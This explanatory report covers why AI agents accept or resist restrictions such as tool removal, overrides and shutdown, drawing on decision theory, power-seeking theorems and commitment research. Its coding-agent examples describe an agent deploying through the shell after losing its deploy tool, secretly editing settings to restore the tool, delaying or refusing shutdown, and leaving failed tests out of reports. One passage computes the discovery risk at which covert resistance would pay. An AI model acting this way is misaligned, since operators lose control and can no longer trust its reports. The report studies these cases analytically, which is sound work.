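# Why AI agents accept or resist restrictions on their actions

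## What counts as a restriction, and what counts as accepting it

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. The people who run agents often restrict them by taking away tools, requiring approval for some actions, replacing an action with a safer one, or switching the agent off. For most machines, the only question is whether the restriction works. AI systems are different, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt them, because they can model their own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Researchers in AI safety, decision theory and machine learning have therefore asked what makes an agent leave a restriction in place or work against it.

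Many of the agents now in use run on language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the outcome. The model only writes text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the requested tool and returns the result to the model. Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats the model's reply as a request, and a permission layer in the harness determines whether the call runs. Because choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps, a restriction can apply to either.

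### A coding agent loses three of its ten tools

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug that makes the payment page fail, and to release the fix today. The agent has ten tools, which let it read files, search the code, edit files, delete files, run the tests, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), fetch web pages, install packages, push changes to the shared repository, and deploy to the live servers. Halfway through the task, the operator withdraws the tools for deleting, pushing and deploying.

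The agent's option set, which economists call a menu, is the set of actions available to it at a given moment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, treats tools as defining this set and finds that general-purpose tools for acting in open environments widen it most. The shell is one such tool. It can do much of what the other nine tools do, including deleting files, so an operator who withdraws three tools but leaves the shell removes fewer options than those three tools provided.

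In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of software practitioners said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 55.1% said they were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards limited risky actions.

### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction is any change that removes some of an agent's available actions, forbids them, or lets someone override them. The operator in the example can impose one in four ways.

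The operator can make an action impossible. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's view, and a rule added mid-task takes effect from the next tool call. A narrower rule leaves the tool visible but blocks matching calls. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls removing the tool revoking and blocking only some calls fencing. The tool's own checks enforce a fence, so an out-of-bounds call fails whatever the model writes. The difference matters for the study of acceptance because an agent without the tool may plan around its absence, while an agent whose call is blocked has to do something next.

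The operator can also forbid an action without making it impossible, for example by writing "do not deploy" in the agent's instructions. According to Anthropic, written instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. If the deploy tool still works, the restriction works only as long as the agent follows it.

An override lets the agent choose and then replaces the choice. Research on shielding, which places a safety filter around a learning agent, includes both overrides and outright removal of options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one shield that acts before the choice and another that acts after it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that the first returns the set of safe actions, while the second modifies an unsafe action. If the agent supplies a ranked list, the second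 shield can take the highest-ranked safe action. An operator also overrides a coding agent by approving a deployment but redirecting it from the live servers to a test server, which Anthropic lists as approving with changes. The agent may not know this happened, because according to HexDocs' *User Input*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's tool, Claude sees the result but isn't told about the change.

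Shutdown prevents all of an agent's later actions. An operator can kill the process, which leaves the agent nothing to decide. If the operator instead sends a message asking the agent to stop, the agent can decide whether to comply, at least until someone kills the process.

An agent accepts a restriction when it leaves the restriction in place and works within it, although it could do otherwise. It resists when it acts to prevent, remove or get round the restriction. An agent that is forbidden an action or asked to stop can choose directly whether to comply. The choice is less direct when a tool is removed or the agent is overridden. An agent that has lost its deployment tool cannot deploy with it, but may be able to find another path to the live servers or get the tool back. If it can do neither, staying within the limit is not evidence of acceptance. Corrigibility is the property of accepting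 correction and shutdown, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligent agent as one that "accepts constraints it could overcome". The paper suggests that this requires one of three conditions: the agent values accepting constraints, the architecture makes circumvention impossible, or the agent lacks the capability to circumvent them. An agent held back only by its architecture or lack of capability could not do otherwise, so its compliance would not count as acceptance here.

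*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that work on permissions assumes the agent follows correctly placed enforcement, while work on AI safety deals with agents that can reason about their constraints and may comply only when monitored. A safety researcher may therefore learn little from a permission log with no violations, even if it reassures a security engineer.

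### Choosing a limit, keeping to it, and acting on it

Three questions are easily confused: which set of options the agent would choose beforehand, whether it keeps to a limit once the limit binds, and whether it acts to change the limit.

Suppose the operator had asked at the start whether the agent should have ten tools or seven. An agent with a preference for flexibility ranks the ten at least as high as the seven, while an agent with a commitment preference strictly prefers the seven. Neither answer determines how the agent will behave later. An agent that chose ten tools might still work without protest after losing three, and one that chose seven might, forty steps in and with the fix ready, look for a way to deploy it anyway.

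An agent can also obey a limit while interfering with how it is applied, so writers on shutdown treat obeying and not interfering as separate requirements. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a request, limits the demand to stated circumstances, and drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. This version still separates shutting down on request from not preventing the request. A coding agent could stop every time its operator asked and still keep the operator from asking, for instance by leaving failed tests out of its progress reports.

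*Human Control* (2023) describes the stages as a chain. An early decision by the agent influences the human, the human's response reaches the agent, the agent decides whether to obey, the system does or does not shut down, and the result has some value for the human. The decision to obey and the shutdown itself are separate links, and they can differ because the shutdown also covers any subagents. For example, a coding agent may stop while a helper it started keeps running.

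Attempts to escape a restriction also differ in when they happen. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) distinguish between steering towards situations where the restriction has less effect, such as by disabling an off switch in advance, and adjusting the present action so that it doesn't trigger the restriction. The coding agent would be doing the first if it moved its work to a machine without the operator's rules, and the second if it reworded a command to get it past a filter.

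Most real responses fall somewhere between silent compliance and sabotage. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a task already under way and gives agents four registered replies: stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the sender's signature. It also counts a reply as non-compliance if it does none of these and carries on with the task. The table extends that range to the coding agent, which has finished a fix and has just lost its deploy tool or received a request to stop.

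| What the agent does | Keeps to the limit? | Acts to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the fix is ready and that it cannot release it | Yes | No |
| Asks for the deploy tool back, and waits | Yes | Yes, through the operator |
| Checks who sent the request before doing more work | Yes, so far | No |
| Postpones stopping until the release is out | No | It delays it |
| Refuses openly to stop | No | No |
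| Says nothing and deploys through the shell | No | No |
| Edits the settings to restore the tool | No | Yes, behind the operator's back |

Asking for permission counts as acceptance, even though the agent is trying to get the limit changed, because the operator still makes the decision. Open refusal is resistance, but the operator can see it and respond. An agent may fail to ask simply because it has no tool for asking. Anthropic warns developers that Claude cannot ask clarifying questions if they give it a fixed list of tools that leaves out the one for asking questions. An agent that ignores a "stop" message that a stranger planted in a file has not resisted its operator, which is why Biyani and colleagues supplied the signature check.

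Looking for another route is the hardest response to classify. If the operator withdrew the deploy tool because it was faulty, releasing the fix through another approved channel may be what the operator wanted. If nothing was supposed to go live today, the same act gets around the restriction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the difficulty to persistence, which an agent needs to be useful on a long project but misapplies when it treats a human intervention as one more setback. A sensible test is whether the new route leads to the outcome the restriction was meant to block. Applying this test requires some knowledge of the operator's purpose, and an agent without it can report the problem or ask.

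### Preference, utility and the Markov decision process

In this report, an agent "prefers" one thing to another if it regularly chooses the first when given both. The word implies nothing about experience or desire. Reid and colleagues use their terms the same way, saying that an agent "plans" if it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. What a model says about its choices is separate from the choices themselves, so Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, measured both whether models endorsed statements, such as ones about accepting shutdown, and how the models behaved in simulated tasks.

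If an agent's choices are consistent enough, a utility function can represent them. It assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Where outcomes are uncertain, the usual theory has the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. Suppose an agent can deploy a release now or wait for the operator's review. A working release today has utility 10, a broken payment page −20, a working release tomorrow 6, and no release 0. Deploying now works with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the page, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting leads to a working release tomorrow with probability 0.95 and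 otherwise to no release, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, and the agent waits. If the utility of a broken page is −2 instead and nothing else changes, the expected utility of deploying rises to 6.4, and the agent deploys.

Formal arguments about shutdown usually assume more than this. Thorstad lists menu-independence among the assumptions in Thornley's argument. It means that an agent that prefers X to Y in one set of options prefers X to Y in every set that contains both. Under this assumption, a coding agent that prefers editing a file to replacing it would keep that preference after losing its deploy tool. Some theorists reject the principle, and whether a given language model satisfies it is an empirical question.

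Much of the research on overrides uses reinforcement learning, in which a designer assigns a numerical reward to what happens at each step and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward. A utility function describes what the trained agent actually pursues, which may differ from the reward the designer chose. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

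The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards averaged over possible futures.

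The coding task fits in three states: bug open, fix ready, finished. Each round of editing costs a reward of −1 and produces a fix with probability 0.8; otherwise the bug stays open. Once the fix is ready, deploying earns 10 and finishes the task, while handing the fix to a colleague earns 4 and also finishes it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy "edit until the fix is ready, then deploy" has an expected return V that satisfies

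V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V)

so V is about 7.6. Withdraw the deploy tool and the best the agent can do is hand over, which brings the figure down to about 2.3. The difference, about 5.3, is what the tool was worth under this reward. Had the designer set the reward for handing over at 10 as well, losing the tool would have cost the agent nothing.

Langlois and Everitt extend the model so that the executed action can differ from the one the policy picked. They represent a restriction as a smaller set of permitted actions in each state. Banned actions get probability zero, and the other probabilities are scaled up proportionally so that they sum to one. Suppose that when the fix is ready, the policy deploys with probability 0.5, hands over with 0.3 and reruns the tests with 0.2. Banning deployment raises the last two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The model also covers overrides, in which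 the supervisor's action replaces the one the policy chose.

### Candidate drivers

Six things might lead an agent to accept or resist a restriction. An agent with a goal may protect its options because any of them could prove useful. It may prefer fewer options if it expects to choose badly from a larger set, or if binding itself changes what others do. It may also do better with fewer options because considering them takes time and computation and invites error. It may defer because it is unsure of its goal and the person restricting it may know better. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal, but accepts that override can become a benefit once the agent no longer treats the goal as settled. The agent's designers may have built it to be corrigible, which means that it doesn't interfere with attempts to correct it or the mistakes made in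 building it, according to an entry on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. Finally, the learning algorithm may be the cause, since some algorithms ignore changes to the agent's actions and others produce agents that go to some lengths to avoid them.

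## Why more options usually help an agent with a goal

An agent that picks the best action open to it cannot do worse by having more actions to pick from. To see why, let M be the agent's option set and U(a) the utility of action a. Before choosing, the agent may learn things that affect these utilities, such as whether its tests pass. The value of the set in advance is

V(M) = E[max over a in M of U(a)]

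where "max" picks the highest utility once the agent has learned what it is going to learn, and E averages over the things it might learn. Now remove some actions, leaving a smaller set N. Whatever the agent learns, the best action in N is also in M, so the best action in M is at least as good. Since this holds in every case, it holds on average, and V(N) can never exceed V(M).

Suppose the coding agent has nearly finished its fix, and a final round of tests will show whether the fix works, which it does with probability 0.7. Deploying a working fix has utility 10, deploying a broken one −20, and handing the fix to a colleague 4 in either case. An agent with both options deploys if the tests pass and hands over if they fail, so V(M) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Without the deploy tool it always hands over, and the value is 4. The loss of 4.2 is the probability that deploying turns out best,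 0.7, times its margin over handing over, 6. In general,

V(M) − V(M without a) = P(a is best) × (average margin over the next-best action when a is best)

A tool adds nothing to the value if using it is never the best action. Suppose the agent could also delete the repository, with a utility of −50 regardless of the test results. Removing the delete tool would leave the value at 8.2.

Much of an option's value depends on what the agent expects to learn before it chooses. If the coding agent had to choose before the tests ran, the expected utility would be 1 for deploying and 4 for handing over. It would hand over whether or not it had the deploy tool, so losing the tool would not lower its expected utility.

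The derivation assumes that an agent loses nothing by ignoring options it doesn't use, and that those options don't affect anybody else's behaviour. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes how each assumption can fail. A larger menu takes more deliberation, so an agent can rationally prefer a curated list, and an agent with a larger menu than its neighbours may provoke resentment and competition. When ignoring options does carry a loss, V(M) has to include a penalty that depends on the size or contents of M. When other people react to the menu, U(a) depends on M as well as on a. For example, a colleague who knows that the coding agent can deploy may stop reviewing its fixes carefully, which makes handing over less valuable even if the agent never deploys anything. Either failure can make the smaller set strictly better, and several of the other drivers work this way. The formula also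 uses the same U to value the set and to choose from it, so it leaves out agents that expect their preferences to change before they choose.

### Preference for flexibility

Economists reached the same inequality by working backward from choices between menus to what could explain them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person with a preference for flexibility who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Someone who already knew which item they would take would value two combined menus only as much as the better of the two. Kreps allows the combined menu to be worth more than either menu alone. This is the case for the coding agent, for which deploying alone is worth 1, handing over alone is worth 4, and having both options is worth 8.2. His theorem represents a person with this preference as uncertain about their future tastes.

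When nobody can inspect an agent's goal, its choices can still suggest that it is uncertain about its future needs. If it gives something up to keep two tools when either would do the present job, it behaves as though it does not know which one it will need. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) used a richer set of choices than Kreps had, and showed that a person's choices then identify an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. Their theory also allows a person to strictly prefer a smaller menu because they value commitment in some contingencies.

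### The instrumental convergence argument

The inequality concerns one agent with one goal, so it supports a prediction about AI agents in general only if the same options help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that self-preservation, resources and a few other means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Shutdown takes away all of an agent's later options, so the thesis implies that agents with very different goals would try to avoid it.

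Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In his paper on the shutdown problem, he applies this to self-preservation. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. The argument therefore needs a premise about all of the agent's goals and how the agent weighs them.

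Whether an agent pursues something useful also depends on what it would have to give up to get it. Gallow notes that a billion dollars would help him, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would merely delay the milk by gathering resources or improving itself.

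The derivation still holds despite these objections, because U can represent everything an agent cares about, including respect for its operator. But the objections show that an agent won't necessarily act to keep its options just because it would be better off with more of them. Acting to keep an option has consequences of its own. If the coding agent can keep its deploy tool only by deceiving the operator, and it cares about honesty, the deception counts against trying.

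### POWER and the symmetry argument

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the convergence thesis. They take a Markov decision process without specified rewards and ask what an optimal policy would do under each possible assignment of rewards.

Their measure of how well a state s places an agent to achieve a range of goals is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

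Here γ is the discount factor, R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V*(s, γ) is the highest expected return the agent can get under R starting from s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state it cannot leave collects the same reward for ever, so the POWER of that state is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there will pick the better of the two, so the POWER of its state is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3.

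These figures depend on the distribution. If the shutdown state is the only one with any reward, it has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use symmetry to get a result that holds across distributions. At a fork, for example, going left might lead to one end state and going right to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left end state and one of the right end states puts the highest reward on the right, which makes right strictly better. No two reward functions that favour left become the same function after this swap, so at least as many favour right as left. The argument also works for more complicated branches if the right branch contains a copy of the left one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available on the left into one available on the right.

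Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in a special sense. They group together all the ways of assigning the same list of rewards to the states, and call each group an orbit. Most reward functions favour going right if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour right as strictly favour left. They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit counts equally.

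### One shutdown state against three other end states

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties almost never happen and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best a quarter of the time. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four states, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better in another state.

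If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the formula for V(M) gives an average of 0.8 for the best of four options, compared with 0.5 for shutdown alone. An operator who forces the agent to shut down therefore lowers its average reward by 0.3, while one who removes the shutdown option lowers it by only 0.05. These averages cover agents with very different rewards, and a quarter of them lose nothing from forced shutdown because they would have chosen it anyway.

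Turner and colleagues prove a general result for policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. If an agent can reach several states in which it could remain indefinitely, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. Many models represent shutdown as one such state, so optimal policies in those models tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. For discount factors slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously, but they leave the corresponding result about optimal actions to future work. They also construct an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, which a few goals with very large gains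 can raise.

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes some input, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player ends up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever it selects death, rearranging the input makes it select something else. If there are n such rearrangements and they all lead to different inputs, then inputs that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to one. For example, death has the highest reward in two of the six arrangements of three rewards. Even a procedure that ignores rewards and selects death only when given the number 1, out of the numbers 1 to 6, meets the condition. A procedure that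 always selects death does not, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that would shut down whatever its other goals were.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the condition to training, since changing the reward function can change which policy training produces. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful method is one that designers can use for many different tasks.

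### From counting goals to predicting them

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) concludes from these theorems that a very intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, given that most possible goals conflict with human ones. Thorstad denies that counting reward functions supports this prediction. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two values swapped would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that describe criminals. The number of such rearrangements does not make it more likely that he would have grown up to be a criminal. Similarly, training determines an agent's goals, and it need not make every rearrangement equally likely.

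He also describes a variant called the Dreamland Problem, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers can easily remedy shutdown avoidance by adding a Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. This second possibility is more plausible, and it also undermines the one-in-four figure, because shutdown is best half the time if the three other end states are alike enough to share a single reward.

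Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to connect the counting argument to training. They start with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

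Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else, and assume that it cannot return to any state it saw in training. Rewards in the new states did not affect training, so rearranging them produces another training-compatible goal. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 50 once by shutting down, or a reward of 3 at every step from the next one on by staying in another state. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits, worth 30 in total, so shutdown is better. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 3 and the other state 500. With n states to which the agent can keep returning, and a discount factor high enough for each to count as more than one visit, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then favour avoidance,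 which is three quarters when n is 3. Shutdown is at a further disadvantage in this model compared with Turner and colleagues' earlier one, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once instead of repeatedly.

To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar make the simplifying assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the training-compatible set. Thorstad rejects this assumption. People learn about theft in general, and this guides them even in new situations, such as coming across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If past experience placed no limits on behaviour in new situations, they would be as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. AI agents also learn general features of situations that carry over to unfamiliar ones, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings would probably honour them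 in many new ones. CoinRun partly supports him, because the agent that went wrong had learned a goal close to the intended one. But it also shows that training can leave open which goal an agent learns, and that the difference can matter later. Thorstad accepts that agents may get too little experience of shutdown requests during training.

### A reply that does not count goals

The best reply to these objections is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney describes an agent's options as a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This holds for any distribution over utility functions that treats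 outcomes symmetrically, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes.

He proves a stronger result for cases where the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The larger set then contains every lottery close to the agent's favourite in the smaller set, including one that shifts a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others therefore does better with the larger set. This proof requires no count of goals and no assumption about how training selects them, so it avoids the objection that defeats the inference from orbits to probabilities.

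To apply these results to survival, Tarsney adds the premise that an agent could get the same outcome as being destroyed by staying alive and doing nothing. He calls this premise an idealisation, and Thorstad's point about whole sets of goals also applies here. Once an agent has refused a shutdown request, it can no longer bring about the outcome in which it complied. If it cares about complying, refusal rules out something it values, and neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney says that real choices rarely satisfy his conditions, since most actions rule out some possibilities and make others available. When he relaxes the definition so that one set need only contain a relabelled copy of the other, he can prove no more than that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. He thinks the results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that could gain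 absolute or nearly absolute power.

Gallow, who also models an agent with randomly drawn desires, finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices later but no general bias towards survival. *The Veto Variable* replies that we don't need to assume random goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep running, shutting the agent down early makes that goal harder to achieve by definition. The paper concedes, however, that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

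### How much an agent would risk to keep an option

The formula for V(M) can supply the magnitude when the agent's utilities are known. Tarsney considers an agent that can settle for a less powerful position or accept a probability p of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful one. If V(M) is the value of keeping all the options, V(N) the value after the restriction, and B the utility of the bad outcome, the gamble is worthwhile when

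p < (V(M) − V(N)) / (V(M) − B)

Suppose the coding agent could keep its deploy tool by secretly changing the operator's settings, and that being discovered would give it a utility of −20. Its expected utility is 8.2 with the tool, V(M), and 4 without it, V(N), so it gains by trying if the risk of discovery is below 4.2/28.2, or about 15%. If handing the fix to a colleague had utility 9 instead of 4, losing the tool would lower the agent's expected utility by only 0.7, and the threshold would fall to about 2%. The threshold is zero for an option that the agent would never use.

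This driver therefore predicts that an agent will resist a restriction more when the options it would lose are more useful for its goal. Resistance should be weaker when another tool does nearly the same job, and an agent that only wants to finish its task should have no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done. Experiments that interrupt an agent halfway through a task test this driver when its effect should be strongest. If an agent takes risks to keep a tool it would never use, something other than the tool's value must explain its behaviour.

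The prediction also depends on what else the agent values. Suppose the agent cared about respecting its operator's decisions, so that secretly changing the settings in itself lowered its utility by 5. A successful attempt would then be worth only 3.2. Accepting the restriction is worth 4, so the agent would leave the settings alone even if it were certain that nobody would find out.

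## When an agent prefers fewer options: temptation, regret and bargaining

The proof that extra options cannot hurt an agent fails if its preferences change before it chooses, if options it doesn't use still make it worse off, or if other people react to what it can do. Any of these can give the agent a commitment preference, meaning that it strictly prefers a smaller set of options.

### Agents that foresee their own change of mind

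Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asks whether someone who makes the best plan today will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, the weight a person gives a future date depends on how far away it is, so the relative importance of two future dates can change as time passes.

Suppose a coding agent gives a weight of 1 to the current step, 0.5 to the next step and 0.4 to the step after that. Releasing a fix without review at step 1 is worth 7, and releasing it after review at step 2 is worth 10. At step 0, the agent values the unreviewed release at 3.5 and the reviewed one at 4, so it plans to wait for the review. At step 1, it values the unreviewed release at 7 and the reviewed one at 5, so it releases the fix without review.

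If the agent foresees this at step 0, it can precommit by removing the quick release or attaching a penalty to it, which is worth up to 0.5. If it can't precommit, it can choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning. As an example of precommitment, Strotz says he took his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used.

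The reversal disappears if the agent discounts at a constant rate. With a factor of 0.8 per step, the comparison is 5.6 against 6.4 at step 0 and 7 against 8 at step 1, so the agent waits for the review both times. The standard Markov decision process has a constant discount factor, so an agent that actually maximised its expected return would not have Strotz's reason to bind itself.

Even an inconsistent agent may prefer to keep its options. Strotz thought that people seldom precommit because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose a reviewer might be unavailable, and an agent that has given up the quick release would then get nothing. If the risk of this is above 12.5%, the commitment is worth less than 3.5 at step 0, and the agent does better to keep the quick release.

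### Temptation without a change of preferences

In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, preferences stay the same over time, but an option can be costly to resist. Their example is a person who wants a vegetarian lunch and will crave a hamburger if the restaurant serves one. The value of an option set M is

W(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

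Here u(x) is the value of x when it is the only option, and v(x) is how tempting x is. The agent later chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces the agent's utility by the difference in v between the most tempting option and the chosen one.

Suppose the coding agent's task is to fix the payment page, but it is tempted to rewrite an old module that already works. Fixing the page has u = 6 and v = 0, and rewriting the module has u = 2 and v = 3.

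| Option set | Highest u + v | Highest v | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Task and distraction | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Distraction only | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With both options available, the agent chooses the task but loses 3 by resisting the distraction. It would give up as much as 3 to remove an option it wasn't going to use. If the distraction had v = 5 instead, its u + v would be 7, and the agent would choose it. The value of having both options would then be 2, so removing the distraction would make the agent better off by 4, even though the agent would have chosen it.

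Only the most tempting option counts in this formula. If the agent could also reformat its notes, with u = 1 and v = 2, removing that option would change nothing while the old module was still there. This follows from an axiom called set betweenness, under which an agent that likes set A at least as much as set B ranks the combined set between them. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might instead accumulate or strike at random, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom is too restrictive. If temptations accumulate, removing a minor distraction can help even while a bigger one remains.

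### What commitment devices achieve over a long task

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study how much an agent can gain by restricting its own future choices. They represent a task as a graph whose points are situations and whose edges are actions with costs or rewards. A present-biased agent multiplies the cost or reward of its next action by a number b greater than 1 and leaves later ones unchanged. A naive agent expects not to have this bias in future, while a sophisticated agent knows that it will.

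When actions have costs, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the lowest possible, whereas a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. When actions have rewards, a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, but a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share.

For example, suppose b = 2 and the agent passes five points in order, where it can stop and collect 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 or 13.03. At the fourth point, stopping seems to be worth 13.72, so the agent would stop there instead of going on for 13.03. At the third, it foresees this and compares a perceived 7.22 for stopping with 6.86 for going on, so it would stop there too. The same reasoning applies at the second and first points, so the agent stops immediately and collects 1. If it could not stop at the fourth point, it would compare 7.22 with 13.03 at the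 third and go on. It would also go on at the first two points, and would collect 13.03.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any graph with n points, where n exceeds b, and any k above 2, removing at most a fraction 2/k of the edges can guarantee at least n^−k of the best possible reward. With 100 points and k = 4, removing up to half of the edges guarantees one part in 100 million. This guarantee is small, but without any commitment device the worst case shrinks exponentially as the graph grows. An agent can also bind itself by adding options. Adding shortcuts that carry no reward but skip the tempting points guarantees more, at least 1/(bn) of the best reward, or one part in 200 for the same 100 points when b = 2. Another device, paying at the start to raise later rewards, still leaves an exponential loss in some graphs.

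These results don't cover restrictions in general. The proof about removing edges covers only removals that leave the best path intact, but an operator who withdraws tools for security reasons may remove part of that path. The agent also needs foresight to want a commitment device, since a naive agent doesn't see the problem.

### Anticipated regret

An agent can also want fewer options because it expects to learn, too late, that another one would have been better. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, defines the regret from choosing p in option set M as

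R(p, M, u) = K × [max over q in M of u(q) − u(p)]

where u is the utility function that turns out to describe the agent's tastes, and K is the strength of regret. The value of the set is the highest expected utility, net of regret, that the agent can get from it:

V(M) = max over p in M of E[u(p) − R(p, M, u)]

Sarver's example is a choice between restaurants. The diner has two equally likely tastes. Beef is worth 4 under the first taste and 2 under the second, while chicken is worth 1 under the first and 4 under the second. A restaurant that serves only beef is therefore worth 3, and one that serves only chicken is worth 2.5. If a restaurant serves both, a diner who orders beef has a regret of 2K under the second taste, or K on average, so ordering beef is worth 3 − K. The menu is also worth 3 − K, because ordering chicken would be worth less, at 2.5 − 1.5K.

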